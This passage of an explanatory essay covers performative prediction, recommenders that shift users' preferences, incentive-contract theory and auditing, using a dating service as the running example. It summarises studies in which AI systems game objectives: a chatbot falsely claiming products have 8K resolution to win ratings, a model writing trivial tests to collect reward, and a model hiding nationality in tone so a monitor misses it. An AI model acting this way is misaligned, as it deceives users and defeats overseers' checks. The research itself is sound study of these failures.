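If the service starts with a forecast of 70%, members choose the hiker 74% of the time. Retraining raises the forecast to 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%, and both eventually settle at 75%. The optimal forecast is nearly 7 points too high, but its average error is lower than that of the 75% forecast because it makes members' choices less varied. Members gain nothing from this, though about 7 in every 100 choose a profile they would have passed over without highlighting.

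Ordinary retraining doesn't reach the optimal forecast because each round treats the latest data as fixed. Retraining changes members only as a side effect. To reach 83%, a method has to account for, or find by chance, how its own forecasts change members.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

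You can't tell from accuracy alone whether a system has changed people. The stable forecast of 75% is exactly right, but only about members the service has already influenced. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that predictors can shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

### When training finds the strategy

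*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes whether an incentive to change users is present, revealed or pursued. It is present if changing users would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the training method would learn to change them, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the system does change them.

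They tested training methods on a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but a learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learners to maximize only the current reward, so they should have defected. A learner that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its future situation, much as a recommender might show a less clickable story now to make a user easier to predict later.

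Learners trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method almost always defected. Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, changed this. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the rewards were the same. Selection favoured learners whose earlier moves had left them in a good position. Learners trained with Q-learning, another common method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs even without this selection. They usually repeated their previous move, so the rewards from earlier cooperation tended to arrive after they cooperated again.

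A company that compares rankers can create the same kind of selection. Suppose it gives each ranker its own group of users for two months, then keeps the one with the most clicks. A ranker that happened to make its users easier to predict could win, even if developers had trained it only to get the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which article a reader will click on. Showing an article raises a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see visit more often. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but changed readers' interests faster and further. Among equally accurate learners, population-based training caused larger changes only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. They tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that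 no learner could benefit from its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

The simulated readers changed because the researchers had written the simulation that way. The experiment shows that a training method can increase such changes, but it doesn't show that real readers would change in the same way.

In the simulation, the audience usually ended up consisting of only one type of reader. A service can therefore become more accurate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a dating service predicts replies correctly 80% of the time for 500 members and 60% of the time for another 500, for an average of 70%. If 300 of the less predictable members leave and everyone else behaves as before, the average rises to about 74%.

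### Measuring and penalizing changes in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared one-step and long-run recommenders in another simulation. The simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain preferences make less random choices, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users toward those preferences.

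The researchers separately scored the items users chose against users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

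The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. The one-step recommender moved people in the same direction, but less far. The penalized version, which gave all three scores equal weight in its objective, lost about 30% of the engagement but did far better on the other two scores.

A real service can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tested a method that uses only records of what users saw and chose. They trained a model on these records to infer preferences and predict the next choice. They could then run the model forward to estimate how a new recommender would change people before deploying it. A penalized recommender trained on this model scored 15.5 in total, close to the 16.1 of one trained with full access to the simulated users.

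The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices and a decision about which preference changes are harmless. For example, someone who joins a dating service caring mostly about looks may come to care more about kindness. Penalizing every shift away from initial preferences would discourage changes that people welcome.

Russell co-wrote the paper and cited it in his testimony to support his claim. But the researchers deliberately built an environment in which a long-run system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and they say that not all real settings will be like this. They also say that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice.

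### How much systems change people

In 2023, Russell told the senators that secrecy at social media companies made large-scale experiments on this question impossible. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues were already working around that problem on X, which lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), they randomly assigned active US users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023.

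*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* found that users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and more conservative in their views on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration. Their party identification did not detectably change, and turning the algorithm off had little effect on users who already had it on. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry partly to people following conservative activists while on the algorithmic feed and continuing to follow them after turning it off. Earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects.

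The X experiment is good evidence that a feed can change people. It doesn't show that they became easier to predict, or that the algorithm promoted this content because of its effect on them. The lasting effect may also come more from changes in the accounts they follow than from changes in their preferences.

A chatbot could try to influence people more directly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot built for the study. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot received hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

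| | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

The one-point shift is not clearly different from zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. One reason for the small effect is that four in ten people in the covert group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added prompts about economic topics. Adjusting for this doubled the estimate, but only to about 0.07 standard deviations. Timing may explain some of the remaining gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards.

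The covert group also found the chatbot more biased and was less willing to keep using it. An optimizer that maximized long-run use might therefore learn to avoid this kind of persuasion.

Nobody rewarded this chatbot for changing people, so the experiment tests whether a system can change users but not whether training would lead a system to do so. The size of the effect suggests how hard the strategy would be to find. By the earlier rule for sample sizes, detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations takes about 14,000 people per group, while detecting the effect of the open conversation takes about 120. A large platform has enough users to detect either, but the small effect would have to compete with much larger gains from showing people things they already like.

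Steering a single choice seems easier than changing a lasting opinion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Persuasion by a language model nearly tripled how often people chose a sponsored title. This kind of influence can benefit a ranker immediately, without making anyone more predictable in future.

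### Influence can make people harder to predict

Russell's argument also depends on influence making people more predictable, which it may not do. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested the effect of social influence in the Music Lab experiments. They invited 14,341 people to listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some chose without knowing what others had done. The rest were randomly divided among eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

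When people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so. Success also became less predictable, since a song's share of downloads differed more between these worlds than between groups of people who chose independently. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

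Social influence can make the next choice easier to predict even as it makes the overall outcome harder to predict. Suppose two songs are equally good, and people who choose alone download each of them half the time. If people follow the crowd, one song might end up with 80% of the downloads, but which one depends on the first few listeners. Anyone who can see the counts can then guess the next download correctly 80% of the time instead of 50%. But an advance forecast that each song will get half the downloads, which would be right if people chose alone, is now off by 30 points.

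A dating service that showed its most-liked members first could have the same effect. It would get better at predicting the next like, but which members became popular would depend more on luck. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later Music Lab experiment with 12,207 people, reversed the songs' apparent popularity and found that for most songs the false popularity became real over time. A dating service that promoted a member because it wrongly predicted they would be popular might later find the prediction confirmed by its data.

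However, better recommendations don't necessarily push everyone towards the same things. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 60-day experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept an old version of the recommender while the other received every improvement released during the test. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, but had little effect on the most obscure ones.

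The researchers, who all worked at Netflix, explain the result with a model in which tastes stay fixed and the system gets better at learning them. This is a plausible alternative to Russell's explanation for rising engagement, but the experiment measured what people watched, not what they wanted. More variety across the audience also doesn't mean that each person is harder to predict, since everyone could settle into a different but very regular habit.

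*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) also found large gains from matching. At Netflix, showing a title to the right people explained seven times as much of the difference in viewing as the general effect of recommending it to anyone. Evidence from other services is mixed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that field studies often disagree about whether recommenders make individual choices more or less diverse, while several simulations found that choices became less diverse.

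### One-step and long-run rankers

The evidence for the three premises is uneven. The first holds in that systems can change people, though the effects in ordinary use range from undetectable to a few percentage points. The second is true of some systems, since Carroll and colleagues describe training for long-term engagement as a growing trend. The third is supported only by simulations in which researchers had set up the environment to reward the strategy. No field study described here shows that a recommender learned to make its users more predictable.

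How much this matters for a ranker depends on whether its training counts later results. Suppose someone visits a feed ten times. Story A has a 50% chance of a click on the first visit and leaves the person's chance of clicking at 50% on later visits. Story B has a 40% chance of a click on the first visit but changes the person so that their chance of clicking on later visits is 60%.

| Story shown first | First visit | Next nine visits | Total expected clicks |
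|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

A one-step ranker shows A, but a ranker trained on all ten visits can learn to show B. If B stopped changing people, the second ranker would switch to A, so it shows B because B changes people.

Suppose B has a 55% chance of a click on the first visit. Both rankers show it, and the person changes in the same way, but the one-step ranker would have shown B even if it changed nobody. A feed full of extreme stories may therefore come from a system that gets immediate clicks from them and changes its users only as a side effect. The harm could be just as great, but making users harder to change would not stop the one-step ranker from showing such stories.

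A dating service trained to produce lasting relationships is scored on what happens after it matches people, so it could also learn to change its members. It might help them recognise a good partner, or it might lower their standards until they stay with a poor one. An objective that measures only whether couples last would reward both changes equally.

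## How to specify an objective when prediction is weak

A dating service that asks former members whether they are still together is measuring the right outcome, but the measure is noisy because luck affects every couple's future. Counting replies is precise, but it measures the wrong outcome. Employers face the same choice when they decide what to pay a bonus for, and economists have worked out much of the theory.

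### Noise and distortion

George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) separates the two faults. In his model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays a bonus on some measure of the results. The measure is distorted if it rewards the tasks in different proportions from their real value, and noisy if luck affects it. With suitable units, the best bonus on a given measure achieves

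Share of the possible gain = cos²θ / (1 + rσ²)

Here cos θ is 1 if the measure rewards tasks in exactly the right proportions and 0 if it is unrelated to their value. The variance of the noise is σ², and r is the worker's aversion to risk. Noise is costly because a risk-averse worker wants extra pay to accept a bonus that depends on luck.

Suppose a unit of a team's effort adds 0.6 to lasting relationships when spent on helping members start conversations, and 0.8 when spent on matching. Replies reflect only the first kind of work, so cos θ is 0.6, and a bonus on replies achieves 36% of the possible gain even if the count is exact. A bonus on lasting relationships has no distortion but is noisy. It achieves 50% of the possible gain if rσ² is 1 and only 20% if rσ² is 4, so it is better than the bonus on replies as long as rσ² is below about 1.8.

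The part of the theory about noise implies that firms should offer weaker incentive pay where results are more uncertain, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) points out that empirical research has struggled to confirm this.

### When part of the job has no measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider jobs in which an important task can't be measured at all. Their main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for scores may lead teachers to neglect the rest. If we leave out noise, the best bonus on the measured task is

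Bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task becomes as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive, and the bonus should be lower than the measured work is worth.

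Suppose a dating service can measure a team's work on conversations, which is worth 3 per unit, but not its work on matching. The team does some of both without a bonus because its members like doing their jobs well. The tasks compete, with C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5. (The cost of effort in this example is ½x² + ½y² + ½xy − 3x − 3y, where x is work on conversations and y is work on matching.)

| Bonus per unit of conversation work | Conversation work | Matching work | Net value if matching is worth 3 per unit | Net value if matching is worth 6 per unit |
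|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 19.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The incentive on a measured task should be weaker when the unmeasured task is more important. If conversations were the team's only task, the service should pay a bonus equal to their full value, 3. But at that rate the team stops working on matching, which isn't measured. The best bonus is 1.5 if matching is worth 3, and zero if matching is worth 6.

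Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more extreme version for home renovation. A homeowner can easily check whether a contractor finished on time, but not how much attention the contractor paid to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and all kinds of effort are equally tiring, then any bonus for speed does harm, and a fixed fee is best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

They also describe two remedies besides weaker bonuses. An employer can restrict competing activities, since constraints can substitute for incentives when performance is hard to measure. It can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. A dating service could, for example, reward one team for catching scammers quickly and pay the matching team a fixed salary.

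### Where the analogy with machine learning breaks

A training algorithm has no risk aversion, so r is zero in Baker's formula and noise costs nothing by itself. The cost of noise comes instead from having too little data. Suppose a service compares many matching policies by following n members under each one. Let τ be the standard deviation of the policies' true effects and σ the standard deviation of the outcome for one member. The squared correlation between the estimated and true effects is

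1 / (1 + σ²/(nτ²))

This has the same form as the noise term in Baker's formula, with 1/(nτ²) in place of risk aversion. The correlations below assume that 10% of members find a lasting relationship and that policies typically differ by half a percentage point.

| Members followed under each policy | Correlation of estimated with true effects |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 |

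A precise proxy is a better guide than the noisy outcome only if it correlates more strongly with the true effects. With 1,000 members per policy, a proxy with a correlation of 0.6 is the better guide, but with 10,000 the outcome is. This correlation is across policies, and the correlation across couples could be quite different. A service could therefore be right to use second dates in its first year but have enough members by its fifth that it should use the outcome instead.

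The lesson about competing tasks applies better here because it doesn't depend on risk aversion. Only one profile can be ranked first, so choosing one that is likely to get a reply displaces one that might lead to a relationship, just as an hour spent on conversations leaves one less hour for matching.

A fixed wage has no good equivalent for a ranking model, though. The workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model do some unmeasured work without a bonus and will follow instructions about how to divide their time. A ranking model with no reward for good matches keeps whatever behaviour it started with, so weakening its incentive to get replies works only as well as that behaviour does.

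### Design options and their costs

The simplest option is to keep lasting relationships as the objective and collect more data. This works if errors in the records don't depend on what the system does. People who left the service in frustration may ignore its surveys, so the service would need to pay a random sample of everyone who joined, including those who left, to answer. It would also have to wait a year or two for each result.

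Averaging can reduce the noise. If the answers to four questions about a relationship correlate at 0.4 with one another, a single answer has a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of its variance comes from what the questions have in common. The average of all four has a reliability of 0.73. But averaging reduces only recording errors, not the effect of luck on a couple's future.

Broadening the outcome can add noise. Suppose 10% of members are in a lasting relationship with someone they met through the service, and 30% are in one with anybody. Detecting a one-point rise takes about 15,000 people per group for the first outcome and 34,000 for the second. But the broader outcome would show whether the service was only replacing relationships that people would have found elsewhere.

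Testing whole policies, instead of predicting which partner suits whom, helps when a change benefits members in general, but it gives up tailoring. Such tests are also harder in dating, because if half of a city's members get a new version, they will date people who have the old one, and each version will affect the other's results. The service can avoid this by giving everyone in a city the same version, but outcomes differ between cities for other reasons. If those differences account for just 0.2% of the variance in outcomes and each city has 1,000 members, the test needs about three times as many people as one that assigns versions to individuals.

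When a proxy works well except at the extremes, it helps to optimize less strongly. If scammers hold the very top places for predicted replies, as in the earlier example, a service could pick at random from a larger group of high scorers, or penalize a new policy for moving far from the old one. This loses some benefit if the proxy is sound, and it can't fix a proxy that is bad throughout its range. In the earlier example of features built on harmful shortcuts, choosing the top 10% instead of the top 1% would only reduce the loss from 0.7 to 0.4.

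A floor is a rule that some goal must not fall below a set level, whatever happens to the rest of the objective. It suits goals that a service can measure for a large group but not predict for individuals. A floor on the predicted success of each introduction would do little, because those predictions hardly vary. A floor on the success rate of a whole policy can work, but it takes a lot of data. A service needs about 11,000 people per group to rule out a drop of one percentage point from a 10% success rate, and about 45,000 to rule out a drop of half a point. The service should keep the floor at a fixed level, because if it compares each version only with the last, ten small losses can each pass the test and add up to a large one.

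The last option is to leave more of the choice to members. They may know things that no record contains, as the Dutch survey respondents did about whether they planned to have children. A member can say that a partner must want children or live nearby, and the service can filter on that without predicting anything. But speed-daters' stated preferences didn't predict whom they would especially like, and choices made on the spot can favour immediate appeal, as with the affirming chat assistant.

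### Judging with hindsight

A service can also keep using people's ratings but ask for them later, when people know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. Only the chatbot could see each product's features, so a shopper who required, for example, a television with 8K resolution relied on the chatbot to find out which products had it.

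A shopper's rating of a chatbot straight after the conversation depends on what the shopper expects to happen, so the chatbot can raise it by creating false expectations. In a simplified example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. To remove this incentive, Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate the purchase and its outcome before the rating. The outcome depends on the product rather than the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating.

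A language model was the judge in training, and the resulting chatbots were then tested on 200 people. In the table, true utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
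| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The simulator didn't have to be very good either. In a separate test with simulated shoppers, average utility was −0.71 after training on immediate ratings, 0.18 with hindsight from a large simulator, and 0.12 with hindsight from the chatbot's own much smaller model.

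Shopping is an easy case because a product either has a feature or it doesn't. Liang and colleagues say that longer processes with several stages will need more elaborate simulations. A relationship simulator would predict who suits whom as weakly as every other method, so it would give a member's possible partners nearly the same score. It could still stop a service from overselling, because telling two people that they are a 98% match may lead them to rate the introduction highly that evening but won't make their simulated relationship last longer. For dating, asking real members three months later would be more informative than any simulation, though slower.

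### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Learning from later outcomes carries a risk of its own. A ranker trained on whether couples last could learn to lower people's standards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for strategies that take several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for all the rewards that follow it. With their method, called MONA, an action earns only

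immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgment, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action will help later. The system can still act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass, so it earned high rewards even though its programs did badly on proper tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

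In another, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

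MONA can't prevent misbehaviour that pays off in a single step, such as flattering a user. It will also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could usually detect and fix such problems. They offer it as preparation for much more capable systems.

Liang and colleagues want judges to see outcomes, while Farquhar and colleagues want to keep outcomes away from them. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a fixed copy of the model then decided each loan, the hidden signals returned. They argue that for very capable future systems, it would be safer to rely on foresight and deal with flattery in other ways.

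Hindsight helps a dating service that is likely to oversell its matches. Approval helps if the service might manipulate members over months, because a human matchmaker could refuse to approve a message meant to make someone feel that they can't do better. But the matchmaker can't predict which couples will last any better than the models can, so approval is a poor way to choose partners. A sensible compromise is to have people write a few policies they understand, and use long-term outcomes only to choose among those.

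### Should weak predictions decide what happens to individuals?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, go further and question the use of individual predictions as a basis for decisions. They examined eight systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then act on the prediction, including tools for pre-trial detention, hiring and child protection. They raise seven objections:

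- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to leave school because of a planned move, in which case tutoring won't help.
- The recorded target may differ from what matters, as arrests differ from crimes.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system will judge.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict. The maker of one hospital tool for predicting sepsis said that it had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a later study found 0.63.
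- Error rates can differ between groups in ways that no adjustment to the algorithm can fully remove.
- People often can't contest a decision, and a proper appeals process would use up much of the money that automation saves.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight systems. They conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. As alternatives, they suggest simple categories, like the age groups used for COVID-19 vaccines, and partial lotteries, which choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

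The reply is that existing methods have faults too. Wang and colleagues themselves present Johnson and Zhang's argument that bureaucratic rules are crude and that officials rarely test whether they work. Human judgment is inconsistent and can be biased. A prediction may explain little of the variance and still be much better than nothing.

In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) predicted how long German jobseekers would stay unemployed. Their model used records of more than 270,000 people and reached an R² of only 0.15. But if an employment office used it to pick 10% of jobseekers for extra attention, the office would find 28% of those who went on to be unemployed for over a year, compared with 10% if it picked at random. If it picked 25% of jobseekers, it would find 56%, compared with 25% at random.

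A decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper found only slightly fewer of these people than the complex model. An office that used the tree could explain its decisions to jobseekers, which would answer part of the objection about appeals. The first objection remains, because finding the people at risk doesn't show that the office can help them.

### When wider provision is worth more

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also ask whether an agency should spend its money on better predictions or on reaching more people. They compare the gains with a prediction-access ratio:

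Ratio = gain from reaching slightly more people / gain from slightly better prediction

If both improvements cost the same, the agency should reach more people whenever the ratio is above 1. The table applies their formula for bell-curve data to an agency that wants to find the worst-off 20% of a population and can screen 20% of it. Each gain is the percentage-point increase in the share of the worst-off that the agency finds.

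| Current R² | Gain from raising R² by 0.01 | Gain from screening 1% more of the population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

A little predictive power is very valuable when the alternative is a pure lottery. After that, wider screening soon becomes the better investment. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that expanding screening helps more than improving prediction for any R² between 0.15 and 0.85. This holds when the people the agency is looking for make up 3% to 50% of the population and the agency can't screen more people than are in that group. Improving prediction becomes the better investment again only when prediction is nearly perfect. Costs can change which investment is better, and the analysis assumes that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm.

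*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) considers help that benefits some people more than others, and compares the value of offering it to more people with the value of better predicting who will benefit. In the simplest model, the ratio of the first value to the second is √R² divided by the share of people who get the help. Suppose a dating service coaches one member in 50, and its predictions of who will benefit have an R² of 0.03. The ratio is then 0.17/0.02, or about 9, so the service should coach more people unless that costs about nine times as much as improving the predictions. This applies only if the coaching helps most people who receive it. It wouldn't justify sending members far more introductions, because each one takes up time and too many could make people less willing to give anyone a chance.

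Wang and colleagues' objections apply less strongly to a dating service than to a court, since members can leave for another app and the service mostly hands out opportunities. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that less justification is needed when the stakes are low and people have a real choice. But if a service hides someone from nearly everybody because it predicts that they will be unpopular, the consequences for that person may be serious, and they will probably never find out why.

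### A sample objective for a dating service

A dating service could combine these options by using one objective to choose between policies and another to rank profiles from day to day. For the first, it would choose the policy π that maximizes

L(π) = share of new members who, two years after joining, are in a relationship that began through the service and that they would choose again

subject to three conditions:

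- Harassment and fraud, as reported in a survey of a random sample of members, stay at or below a fixed starting level.
- The share of members who go on at least one date in their first three months stays at or above a fixed starting level.
- Revenue covers the service's costs.

The words "would choose again" partly guard against policies that work by lowering people's standards, but someone whose standards have been lowered might still say yes. The service should also ask whether the relationship meets the requirements the member wrote down on joining. Revenue is a condition, not part of L, so a policy gets no credit for keeping people subscribed once the service can pay its bills.

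For the daily ranking, the service would first remove candidates who don't meet both members' stated requirements. It would then score each remaining pair by

Score(i, j) = P(i and j go on a date) × P(both want to meet again, given a date)

The score gives replies no weight of their own, though the models can use them as evidence. It is a surrogate for L, and the two-year results would show whether policies that produce more good dates also produce more lasting relationships.

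These predictions mostly capture popularity, so the service should limit how many people see the same profile each week. It could also run a partial lottery, picking at random from the ten highest-scoring candidates in every 100. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the lottery keeps about 70% of the expected gain from always picking the top candidate. It also gives less popular members a chance and produces data about pairs the service would otherwise never try.

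The people who build the system need suitable incentives too. If the company paid the matching team a bonus for longer conversations, the team would have a reason to work around the objective. A salary would be better, perhaps with a small bonus tied to L.

This design is slow and needs many members. If the service tests by city, it needs about 45,000 answers per group to detect a rise in L from 10% to 11%. If half the people it asks respond, it has to follow 90,000 members in each group. A service with 200,000 new members a year could therefore start only one such test a year, and would have to use second dates to choose which policy to test. A service a tenth of that size could detect only a rise of more than three percentage points. It would do better to pool its results with other services, or to rely on second dates, members' own requirements and the conditions on safety and access.

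## How to audit what a system optimizes

A dating service that adopted this objective could still end up with a ranking that depends mostly on replies. Its developers might weight the predictions badly, label past couples wrongly or change the product later. An auditor therefore has to examine what the system does as well as its specification. The five checks below are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest, and the last requires waiting for the outcome itself.

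### Compare accuracy with a benchmark and a ceiling

The auditor first collects the system's predictions for people whose records were not used in training and whose outcomes have since become known. For each outcome the system predicts, including the target, the auditor subtracts the R² of a one-variable regression from the model's R². The difference is the model's skill. If the model barely beats the regression on relationships but does well on replies, it has little basis for tailoring introductions to anything but replies.

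A low R² could reflect a poor model or a low ceiling, so the auditor also needs an estimate of the ceiling, which is easy to get badly wrong. An obvious method is to group couples with identical records and measure how much the group averages differ. Suppose the true ceiling is 0.03 and each group contains three couples. Luck alone will make the averages differ, and the method will on average report a ceiling of

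0.03 + 0.97/3 = 0.35

An auditor who believed this would conclude that the service was wasting nearly all the information in its records. With 100 couples per group, the estimate falls to 0.04.

Statisticians have several corrections for small groups, but they can disagree widely. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, compared them on GoEmotions, a set of texts that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. Only 3.4 people on average labelled each text. Since people disagree about emotions, no classifier can match all of them. If p(y) is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator picks label y, the lowest possible error rate for a text is

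1 − the largest p(y)

When three annotators agree, this formula gives a minimum error of zero, even though a fourth might have disagreed. It therefore makes the task look more predictable than it is. With the emotions merged into seven categories, the formula put the minimum error at 26%, while a method that corrects for the small number of annotators put it at 39%. The classifier under test was wrong 39% of the time, so by the first estimate it could clearly be improved, but by the second it was already as good as possible.

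Inoshita then used some annotators to estimate the minimum error and others to score the classifier, so that the same quirks could not affect both. The irreducible share of the classifier's error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the method. A share above 1 is impossible, so Inoshita treats it as a sign of a problem with the estimate or the test. The only claim that passed every check was that at least about 33% of the error was irreducible, and it holds only for this dataset and its annotators.

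An auditor should likewise use several methods and report the full range of results. Even a precise upper limit on a system's predictive accuracy would show only what the system could optimize, not what it does optimize. For example, a service might have an excellent model of relationships but give it no weight in its decisions.

### Measure what moves the ranking

To find out what affects the ranking, the auditor needs logs of every candidate the system considered for each member, including those it never showed. The logs must include each candidate's final score and the predictions used to compute it. Within each member's list, the auditor regresses the final score on each prediction and records the share of variance that prediction explains.

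When predictions are correlated, an audit needs both the share of the score's variance that each explains alone and the share lost when each is removed from the full regression. Suppose the score adds predicted replies and predicted viewing time, which have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. Either one alone explains 90% of the variance in the score, so removing the other lowers the explained share only from 100% to 90%. An auditor who looked only at that loss would think that neither prediction mattered much.

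If the company can rerun its ranker, the auditor can run a more direct test by replacing one prediction with its average across the list and counting how many of the top ten profiles change. This also works when the ranker combines its predictions in a more complicated way than adding them.

Both methods can miss influences that nobody thought to list. A large share of unexplained variance is a warning sign, but it doesn't identify the cause. Filters that remove candidates before ranking can't be detected from the scores. Auditors also can't determine from the logs whether designers switched targets because relationships were hard to predict; they could learn that only from project records.

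### Check what the label records

A model said to predict "relationship success" may predict something else. In a well-known example, a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted patients' future medical costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. As *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, unequal access to care means that white patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick Black patients, and so cost more. Black patients were therefore less likely to get the extra care than white patients with the same needs.

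The tool would have passed an accuracy check. It predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the measure would also have passed a conventional validity test, because cost reliably measures how much care people use.

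Better prediction can make this kind of problem worse. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives near a clinic and receives care that costs $12,000 a year, while the other lives far away and receives care that costs $7,000. Adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of cost and push the second patient further down the list.

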